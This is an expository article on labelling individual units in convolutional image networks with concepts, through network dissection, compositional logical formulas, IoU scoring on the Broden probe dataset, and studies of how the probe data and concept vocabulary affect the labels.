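# Labelling individual neurons with concepts: network dissection and compositional logical explanations

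## What it means to label a unit with a concept

Network dissection and compositional explanations are two related methods for labelling individual units in neural networks that process images. Nobody decides in advance what each unit should respond to, but after training, some units respond strongly to things that people have words for, such as lamps, snow or airplanes. To find these words automatically, both methods pass a collection of annotated images through a trained network and record where in each image a unit responds. Network dissection then searches for the concept whose annotated regions best match those places, while compositional explanations search for the best-matching logical combination of concepts.

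### A photograph passing through one layer

The networks in question are convolutional neural networks. AlexNet, a 2012 design whose success in the ImageNet classification contest made them popular, is a convenient example. Take a colour photograph of a bedroom, 227 pixels on each side. It enters the first layer as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The layer contains 96 kernels, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 learned weights. The computation places a kernel over the top left corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, which yields one number. Then it shifts the kernel by four pixels and repeats. For an image without an added border, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the number of stops along one side as

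(image width − kernel width) / step + 1 = (227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55.

Each kernel turns the photograph into a 55 × 55 grid, so the 96 kernels produce 96 grids. A further step replaces negative values with zero.

Each grid is an activation map, and the channel that produces it is a unit. Many papers call a unit a "neuron", which can mislead because a unit gives a whole grid of values for each image. But one kernel produces the whole grid, so a unit that responds to a pattern on the left of a photograph will respond to the same pattern on the right. It therefore makes sense to look for one name per unit rather than one per position. Later layers work the same way, but their input is the previous layer's maps instead of colours. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a map of only 13 × 13 values.

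Some researchers use "unit" more broadly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say a unit can be any function that turns the network's input into a single number, including a weighted mixture of neurons. *LINE* (2026) extends neuron labelling to vision transformers, using layers that it treats as one-dimensional, with no grid of positions. Network dissection needs that grid because it compares where a unit is active with where a concept appears, so the rest of this account covers only convolutional channels.

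A value in an activation map depends on only part of the image, which *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines as the receptive field. In AlexNet's first layer, this is the 11 × 11 patch under the kernel. The field grows with depth because each later value is computed from several earlier ones. After the network's last pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, it measures 195 × 195 pixels, most of the photograph.

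Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field influence its output more than those at the edge, because they connect to it through many more paths in the network. Luo and colleagues derived that, in simple stacks of n layers, the theoretical receptive field widens in proportion to n, but the part with real influence widens only in proportion to √n.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of a unit's theoretical receptive field affects its value, using an AlexNet-type network they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, made about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the unit's value changed. At the last pooling layer, the region that mattered averaged 72 pixels on a side, about 14% of the theoretical area. A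 high value in a deep activation map is therefore evidence about a moderately large region of the image around that position, but gives little information about exact edges.

### Outlines drawn by people

The other ingredient is the segmentation annotation, which assigns the pixels of an image to named things. A typical source is ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 everyday scenes. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single expert worker drew a polygon around each object and named it, then did the same for parts of objects, such as the door of a car. Where polygons overlapped, a procedure ordered the objects by depth, with sky and walls at the back, and assigned the overlapping pixels to the nearest object. The concept mask for lamp is the set of all pixels named "lamp" across the images.

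These outlines are good but not exact. Six months later the same expert annotated 61 of the images again, and on average 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. The differences came in roughly equal amounts from boundaries drawn differently, objects named differently (a big car became a truck) and objects left out one of the two times. Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert far more, on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. So even a unit that tracked lamps perfectly would not match masks like these perfectly.

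A probe dataset is a set of annotated images that researchers use only to label units. It need not resemble the network's training data, and running it through the network doesn't change the weights. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled a probe dataset called Broden from ADE20K and several other sources, with annotations for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. A pixel can have several annotations. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black.

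Pixel annotations are useful because knowing which objects a photograph contains doesn't tell us which of them a unit responds to. If a unit responds to bedroom photographs and we know only that each contains a lamp, the unit could be responding to the bed. With pixel annotations, we can check whether the high activations lie on the lamp. Bau and colleagues enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph and keep the positions where the value exceeds a threshold, usually one that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations pass. We say the unit fires at these positions, which together form its unit mask. The unit mask and the concept mask each assign a yes or no to every pixel, so we can score the unit as if it were a lamp detector. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

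A unit is inevitably a crude segmenter. It wasn't trained to trace outlines, and neighbouring values in AlexNet's fifth layer lie 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so the enlarged map consists of soft blobs. Scores are therefore normally low. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report that unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier best matches "airplane", with an IoU of only 9.0%. Yet a simple threshold on the unit's peak value distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a separate dataset, with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The network had been trained on scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar", with no "airplane" label.

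### From looking at pictures to searching for formulas

Before network dissection, people named units by looking at what activated them. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick, Donahue and colleagues treated one unit at a time as an object detector, ran it on about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest activations. Some units responded to people or text, one to red blobs, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

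Zhou, Khosla and colleagues labelled units by surveying paid online workers. They showed the workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, cut down to the regions responsible, and asked them to describe the common theme in their own words. The workers also marked the images that did not fit the theme and sorted it into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In each layer, around 60% of the units received a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Of the 256 units after the last pooling step, 15 detected buildings, six detected lamps and 115 detected no object.

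A survey like this is slow to repeat for every new network. The workers also saw only images to which the unit had responded, so the survey couldn't show how many lamps the unit had missed. Network dissection names units without workers, by scoring each unit against each concept over the whole probe dataset, so it counts the missed lamps too. However, it can only choose labels from a fixed list. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether the automatic labels described a unit's strongest image patches, for units that people had already managed to interpret. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited set of colours and textures. Sometimes the human and automatic labels were different readings of the same images, as when people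 called a unit "windows" and network dissection called it "chequered".

Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves, in which case there would be little point in naming units. In the same study, Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A later step can undo the rotation, so the rotated layer supports the same classifications. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network, at least, single units match concepts far better than random mixtures do. The experiment does not show whether carefully chosen mixtures would do better still.

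A single word can describe a unit poorly even when the unit behaves consistently. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the word with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. Its standard example is unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Network dissection labels this unit "bullring", the closest match on its list of concepts, with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. It includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis and volleyball courts, but excludes football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general.

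Later work has mostly tried to avoid relying on a fixed list of concepts. Researchers have trained models to write free descriptions of what a neuron responds to, and have built an AI agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) recounts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the formulas but uses a segmentation model to draw the masks, so users can add concepts nobody has annotated by hand. The underlying comparison has changed little. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) still defines the best formula as the one whose regions in the probe dataset overlap most with those where the neuron's activation lies in a chosen range.

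### Three claims of different strength

Labelling a unit "lamp" strictly means that, on a given probe dataset and at a given threshold, the pixels where the unit fires match the pixels annotated as lamp better than they match those of any other concept in the vocabulary. This is easy to check, but the same unit may receive a different label with other images, another threshold or a larger vocabulary.

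A unit labelled "lamp" may also fire for other things, and it may fire only for some lamps. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit is shown images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires for the first three. Scored by whole images instead of pixels, "pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. If "pet" were missing from the vocabulary, the best label would be "dog", even though the unit fires just as readily for cats. The formula "dog OR cat" would restore the perfect score, which is why formulas are attractive. A label can also be too broad, as "lamp" is for all six lamp units in the 2014 survey, each of which responded to a particular type of lamp. The score also leaves out anything that activates the unit more weakly, because the unit mask keeps only the highest activations.

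A polysemantic unit responds to two or more unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A different kind of claim is that the network uses the unit for the concept, for instance that it classifies the photograph as a bedroom partly because this unit responded to a lamp. Overlap cannot establish this, since it relates the unit only to the image, not to anything the network computes afterwards. For example, Bau and colleagues (2020) also dissected a generator, a network that produces pictures instead of classifying them. Its unit 381 is active where lamp shades appear in the finished picture. The unit is scored in the same way as a classifier's units, but it helps draw lamp shades. It cannot be detecting them, because it activates before the picture exists.

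In classifiers, too, a unit's selectivity does not always indicate its importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites and re-examines an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on their formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. They add that a missing label does not prove the concept is absent, since it may be spread over many units. To get evidence that the network uses a unit, one has to intervene by setting the unit's output to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and seeing which predictions get worse.

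## Computing a single-concept label

Network dissection gives every unit in a chosen layer one concept and one score. The steps below follow the 2017 procedure of Bau and colleagues.

### What Broden contains

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, combines five existing datasets. ADE20K provides scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds more parts. OpenSurfaces provides materials such as metal, and the Describable Textures Dataset provides textures such as "swirly".

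| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376 classes, but Bau and colleagues report 1,197 concepts. This may be partly because some words belong to two categories. A door, for example, can be an object in a room or a part of a car. Their released code allows for such words and assigns each a primary category.

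Annotators outlined objects, parts and materials, but they gave scene and texture labels to whole images. The concept mask for "street" therefore contains every pixel of every street photograph, including the sky and the parked cars. A program, not a person, labels the colours by looking up each pixel's red, green and blue values in a table and picking the most probable of eleven colour names.

The five datasets did not use the same names, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym until each class corresponded to one English word. They ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They dropped words for position, such as "left" and "top", so Pascal-Part's label "left front cat leg" became the two labels "cat" and "leg". They also dropped any label with fewer than 10 images.

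Researchers still use these annotations, both to label units and for other purposes. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses images and masks from Broden to train small classifiers that recognise concepts from the activations of a ResNet-50. It keeps only the 148 objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area.

### From activation maps to unit masks

The first step is to run every probe image through the network and store each unit's activation map. In AlexNet's fifth layer, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 values, so a probe dataset of 10,000 images would yield 1,690,000 values per unit.

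The next step sets the activation threshold. For each unit k, the procedure pools the values from all positions in all images and finds the number T that only 0.5% of them exceed:

P(a > T) = 0.005,

where a is one of the unit's activations. With 1,690,000 values, 8,450 would lie above T. Every unit gets its own threshold, because one unit's activations may peak at 5 and another's at 500. But a unit has the same threshold for all images, so it can fire over half of one photograph and nowhere in the next hundred.

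The activation map is much coarser than the concept masks, so the procedure then enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. This places each value at the centre of its receptive field and fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values. For example, the enlarged map has the value 7 halfway between neighbouring values of 10 and 4. The placement is approximate, because a unit may respond to something off the centre of its receptive field. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, notes that this would shift the enlarged map by a few pixels.

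Finally, every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T becomes 1, and every other pixel becomes 0. If T were 6, the halfway point in the example would belong to the unit mask. Since T comes from the original values and the mask from the interpolated ones, a unit's masks cover roughly rather than exactly 0.5% of the pixels.

The original code takes about 40 minutes to label the units in AlexNet's fifth layer. A later version, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, takes about 20 minutes for a ResNet-18 and two hours for the much larger DenseNet-161. It enlarges the activation maps with a faster function, which changes the results slightly, so a unit near the threshold may count as a detector in one version but not the other.

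### Scoring the unit against every concept

The procedure now compares the unit's masks with the masks of each concept c in Broden. Write M(x) for the unit mask on image x, L(x) for the concept mask on the same image, and |·| for the number of pixels in a mask. The score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where both sums run over images. The division happens only once, after the adding up, so a photograph with a large lamp affects the score for "lamp" more than one with a small lamp. Photographs without lamps matter too, because wherever the unit fires in them, the union grows and the score falls.

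The sums leave out images that have no annotation in the concept's category. Without this rule, a unit could be penalized for detecting a concept correctly. For example, a photograph of a woven lampshade from the texture dataset has the label "woven" but no object labels, so if a lamp unit fired on it, the formula would count those pixels as an error. The rule also means that when concepts from different categories are compared as labels for a unit, their scores come from different sets of images. "Lamp" is scored on images with object annotations, "woven" on the texture photographs, and "red" on all of Broden.

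The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept. Other concepts may also pass this cutoff, but the unit gets only one label. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks ranked.

### A lamp detector in numbers

Unit 13 in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes is a real lamp unit, which Bau and colleagues show on their project page. The following numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the images with object annotations have 1,000,000 pixels in total. The unit fires on 5,000 of them, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both masks. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels, so

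IoU = 2,000 / 23,000 = 0.087.

If no other concept scores higher, the unit's label is "lamp". Its IoU of 0.087 is above the 0.04 threshold, so it also counts as a lamp detector. Yet 60% of the pixels where it fires (3,000 of 5,000) are not on lamps, and it misses 90% of the lamp pixels (18,000 of 20,000).

The score is nonetheless far above chance. Lamps cover 2% of the pixels, so 5,000 pixels picked at random would include about 100 lamp pixels, for an IoU of 0.004. The highest IoU this unit could have reached, by firing only on lamps, is 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25, because the lamps cover four times as many pixels as the unit mask.

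IoU depends on the sizes of the masks as well as their overlap, so the concept with the largest overlap does not always become the label. Suppose walls cover 200,000 pixels in the same images and the unit fires on 2,500 of them. This overlap is larger than the one with lamps, but the union is 202,500 pixels, so the IoU is only 0.012. Now suppose the vocabulary also contains the lamp part "shade", which covers 4,000 pixels, and the unit fires on 1,000 of them. This overlap is the smallest of the three, but the union is only 8,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.125 and the unit's label changes from "lamp" to "shade".

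Real scores are similar in size. Bau and colleagues examined networks trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The best unit for "train" scored 0.293 in ResNet-152, 0.145 in GoogLeNet and 0.126 in VGG-16. For "house", the best scores were 0.142, 0.137 and 0.070. Some top units also fire on things outside their label, as the invented lamp unit does. A GoogLeNet unit that scored 0.152 for "dog" also responds to horses, and one that scored 0.144 for "airplane" responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

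### Counting the different concepts in a layer

To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector in the layer. Six lamp detectors add only one to this count. Bau and colleagues call the count a measure of the layer's interpretability, although it covers only concepts in Broden.

The count can depend on how the six categories are treated. Under the published definition, each unit contributes only its best concept overall, whereas a sample script in the 2017 code takes the unit's best concept within each category. With the script, a unit that scores 0.06 for "car" and 0.05 for "chequered" counts twice, as an object detector and as a texture detector. Totals from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same counting method.

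**Training data.** Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, whose 1.2 million images mostly show one main object each. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give exact figures for objects in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects |
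|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Bau and colleagues suggest that scene training favours object detectors because a scene consists of several objects. The two ResNets also show why the researchers count concepts rather than units. The one trained on ImageNet has more object detectors, but they cover fewer objects. Its most common label is "dog", which makes sense because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 dog breeds. If some of those units distinguished between breeds, the concept count would not reflect it unless Broden labelled the breeds.

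Zhou, Bau and colleagues rank the architectures they tested, from most to least interpretable, as ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. The evidence for depth is weak, because GoogLeNet has more layers than VGG-16 but ranks below it. The order also depends on the training data, since the VGG trained on ImageNet ranked below all three GoogLeNets in the 2017 comparison.

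The number of units in the layer also affects the count of unique detectors. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units and ResNet-152's has 2,048, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG ranked first. They also widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers that normally follow it. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. This may mean that AlexNet cannot separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes.

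In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, while most object and part detectors appear in the fifth. Bau and colleagues (2020) updated the procedure to use the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and to draw masks for 1,825 concepts with a segmentation model. They found a similar pattern in a VGG-16 scene classifier, where the last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 objects and 22 parts, compared with 28 objects and 25 parts two layers earlier.

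A self-supervised network learns from a task whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label the images. The tasks in the 2017 comparison included putting the pieces of a picture in order, tracking objects through video, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, and adding colour to grey photographs. All but one of the networks used AlexNet or a close variant. None of the self-supervised networks came close to the detector counts of networks trained on labelled images, and the self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

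The detectors varied with the training task. The colouring network, which takes only grey images as input, had almost no colour detectors. In the tracking network, the best matches were "chequered" at 0.167, "grass" at 0.120 and "red" at 0.100. The sound network had detectors for cars and heads, though they scored only about 0.06. Bau and colleagues point out that recognising cars and heads is useful for predicting sounds, and they propose that units come to represent whatever the task requires. Newer self-supervised methods may behave differently.

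Training on captions gave a better result. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to help caption photographs, many object detectors emerged. The network had no class labels to learn from, but the captions named objects.

Bau and colleagues also trained several versions of AlexNet on Places205, a dataset of 205 kinds of scene, changing one training condition at a time. Three versions that differed only in their random starting weights had similar counts. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

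Batch normalisation had the most striking effect. It rescales each unit's activations during training so that they keep a similar average and spread, which speeds up learning. The number of unique detectors fell sharply, even though accuracy was 50.5%, against about 50.0% for the ordinary versions. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to mix its units during training, much as their deliberate random rotation did, but they did not test this. Batch normalisation doesn't always prevent interpretable units, since ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had the highest count of all.

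The versions of AlexNet had nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. However, when Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions, the layers with more object detectors tended to do better. Much of this trend may come from the gap between two groups, since the self-supervised networks were low on both measures and the supervised ones were high. The best layer came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the one trained on Places365.

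Researchers still report counts of this kind, for mixtures of units as well as single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) searches for useful mixtures of units in a ResNet-18 and scores them by network dissection with the same cutoff of 0.04. Of 512 learned mixtures, 407 passed, and they matched 269 different concepts. Of these, 165 were scenes and 66 were objects.

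## Choosing the probe dataset and the concept vocabulary

Network dissection can only label a unit with a concept from its annotated list. If a unit responds to something that isn't annotated, it may get the name of a related concept that overlaps enough with the unit mask. If no concept overlaps enough, every score stays below the cutoff of 0.04 and the unit does not count as a detector, although a person might easily see what it responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge these low scores as a limit of Broden. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists the need for a comprehensive set of concepts among the method's strong assumptions.

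A wrong label is harder to notice than a low score. Broden's textures include "lined" and "striped", but neither specifies a direction. In the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", while network dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Someone who saw only that label would conclude that the unit has to do with streets.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a unit fires on 5,000 pixels, all of them on horizontal lines of some kind. Crosswalks cover 3,000 pixels in the probe images, and the unit fires on 1,000 of these. Window blinds cover 10,000 pixels, and it fires on 1,500. The scores are

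crosswalk: 1,000 / (5,000 + 3,000 − 1,000) = 0.143
blind: 1,500 / (5,000 + 10,000 − 1,500) = 0.111.

The unit is labelled "crosswalk" with a score far above the cutoff, although 80% of its mask lies outside crosswalks. If we remove the crosswalks from the probe dataset, the same unit is labelled "blind".

### One network, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much labels depend on the probe dataset in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They took one ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and labelled its penultimate-layer units twice with NetDissect Lite, first using Broden's 19,733 ADE20K images and then its 10,103 Pascal images.

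With both datasets, 123 units passed the cutoff. Of these, 60 received very different labels. (The paper's appendix, which lists every unit, puts the number at 69.) Some examples:

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
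| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the first three pairs as the same or similar and the last three as different. The line is partly a matter of taste. They accept "runway" and "airplane" as similar but list two units labelled "car" and "bus" among the disagreements. But many of the pairs have nothing in common. Seven of the 123 units get the label "pool table" with ADE20K and seven different labels with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV.

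Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units do not explain the disagreement. If unit 239 were polysemantic, it would respond to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset would bring out one of them. To test for this, they scored each unit against the concept that the other dataset had suggested. Unit 239 scored only 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20K and 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal. Of the 69 units in the appendix, only seven scored above 0.04 for both of their concepts on the same dataset.

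A concept can score below 0.04 just because it is rare, so that conclusion is too strong. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. If a dog fills 3% of each photograph it appears in, dogs cover 0.015% of all pixels in ADE20K. A unit mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so even a unit that fired on every dog would have an IoU of at most 0.015 / 0.5 = 0.03. Different names for the same concept can also cause disagreements. Nine of the units whose labels disagree are labelled "bus" on Pascal but score exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20K, presumably because the annotation there is "autobus".

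A unit could get unrelated labels from two probe datasets without being polysemantic in any interesting sense, because the top 0.5% of activations pass the threshold whatever the images contain. A unit that responds to horses will therefore pass the threshold somewhere even in a dataset with hardly any horses, and its label will come from whatever is there. Ramaswamy and colleagues also suspect that differences between the two datasets are responsible, though they did not test a particular mechanism.

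TCAV has the same problem as network dissection. It represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, found by training a simple classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it. For 32 common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one direction from each dataset and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, close to what unrelated directions would give, even though both classifiers recognised their concepts well.

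In another test, they predicted the network's scene classes from the objects annotated in each image. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

### Matching the probe images to the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble those the network was trained on. Sharing a subject is not enough, because datasets can show the same subject differently. For example, ADE20K's bedroom pictures show whole bedrooms, whereas Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. Few of Pascal's pictures would activate a unit that responds to bedside lamps.

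Ramaswamy and colleagues also propose a way to measure how closely the probe images resemble the training images. They replace the trained network's last layer, which turns features into scene classes, with a new one trained on the probe images alone to reproduce the original network's predictions. The features are unchanged, so if the new layer reproduces the predictions poorly, the probe images must be a poor substitute for the training images. For the Places365 network, the new layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. For a network that classifies birds, probed with test images from its own dataset, it reproduced 89.3%. The researchers regard these figures as upper limits on how much of a network's behaviour an explanation based on the probe dataset could account for.

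By this measure, ADE20K is the better choice for a Places365 network, though still imperfect. The advice is hard to follow for most other networks because few datasets have the necessary annotations. Annotating the training images themselves is not an obvious solution either, since Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that it may lead to overfitting.

A probe dataset that is a poor match for the network's task can produce absurd labels with high scores. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to label the units of a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. Among the best matches for the highest activations were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, neither of which has anything to do with the network's task. Some units do respond strongly to images of pool tables, but this reveals little about what those units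 do with photographs of birds. An IoU of 0.328 is higher than that of any network dissection label quoted so far, so a high score does not show that the dataset was well chosen.

### Which concepts, and how many

The other choice is the concept vocabulary. People often use concepts to explain a network's final answer, for example that it recognised a bathroom by the toilet and the shower. This assumes that toilets and showers are easier for the network to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when the images a classifier ranks first contain the concept, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

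The concepts were much harder than the classes. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. For CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, it was 2.3% for the annotated attributes and 65.9% for the species.

Explanations produced in practice have the same weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at ten randomly chosen scene classes and the five concepts that an existing method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, ranked as most important for each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet". They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

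Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since Places365 has more than 4,000 training photographs per scene class on average, whereas some Broden concepts appear in little more than ten images. The finding also matters less for a unit's label, which only describes an overlap, than for an explanation of a class. But a concept with a dozen examples is still a poor basis for a label, because one or two photographs can determine its score.

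Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In the main task, a worker saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked those that were present. The page added up the weights of the ticked concepts into a score for each of four scenes, and the worker guessed which scene the network had predicted. If the worker ticked exactly the right concepts, the correct answer had the highest score. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

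| Explanation | Time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The workers spent more time on longer lists and missed more of what was in the picture. The concepts barely helped them predict the network's answer. The differences in the last column are small compared with the spread between workers, which was over 20 percentage points in every group. In a second task, the workers saw how the accuracy of explanations increased with the number of concepts, and chose the length they preferred from five options. Most (82%) picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% picked 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise keeping explanations below 32 concepts.

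They contrast this limit with the 1,197 concepts that network dissection uses, but the comparison is a little unfair because a program searches those concepts and the reader of a label sees only one. The limit applies to what the reader has to take in, such as a long formula or a weighted sum, so it is no reason to search a smaller vocabulary.

### Ways to get more words

A segmentation model, which is a network that divides an image into named regions, can annotate images that no person has outlined. Bau and colleagues (2020) used one trained on ADE20K. This let them label the neurons of a network trained on Places365 using held-out Places365 photographs, which largely solves the problem of probe images that don't match the training images. They could also annotate the images a generator produces, for which no human annotations could exist beforehand.

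It improved the vocabulary less. Bau and colleagues used 1,825 concepts, but only 335 of them are kinds of object, compared with 584 of Broden's 1,197. Another 4 × 335 = 1,340 are the top, bottom, left and right halves of each kind of object, which they added as separate concepts.

The segmentation model's masks are less accurate than human annotations. Their mean IoU with those annotations was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score then measures its agreement with the segmentation model, whose mistakes could raise or lower the score. If the unit and the model both mistake helicopters for airplanes, the unit will look like a better airplane detector than it is.

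**Concept hierarchies.** According to La Rosa and Gilpin, *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu, 2023) uses an ontology to infer annotations for broader concepts from existing ones. An ontology is a structured list that records, for example, that a cat is an animal. Pixels marked "cat" then also count as "animal", so a unit that fires for many kinds of animal can get a fitting label without anyone drawing new outlines. The method can only infer broader concepts from narrower ones, so it cannot turn an outline marked "dog" into one marked "terrier". It also cannot help label a unit that responds to horizontal lines, because the things that have horizontal lines do not share a category in the ontology.

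Recording that a photograph contains a lamp takes much less work than outlining the lamp. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov et al., 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whole images and can therefore use large collections such as ImageNet. INVERT reduces each activation map to one number, such as its average, and measures how well this number separates images with the concept from images without it. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept has a higher value than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

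The drawback is that the score does not depend on where in the image the unit fires, so a lamp unit may be mislabelled as a bed unit if lamps and beds usually appear in the same photograph.

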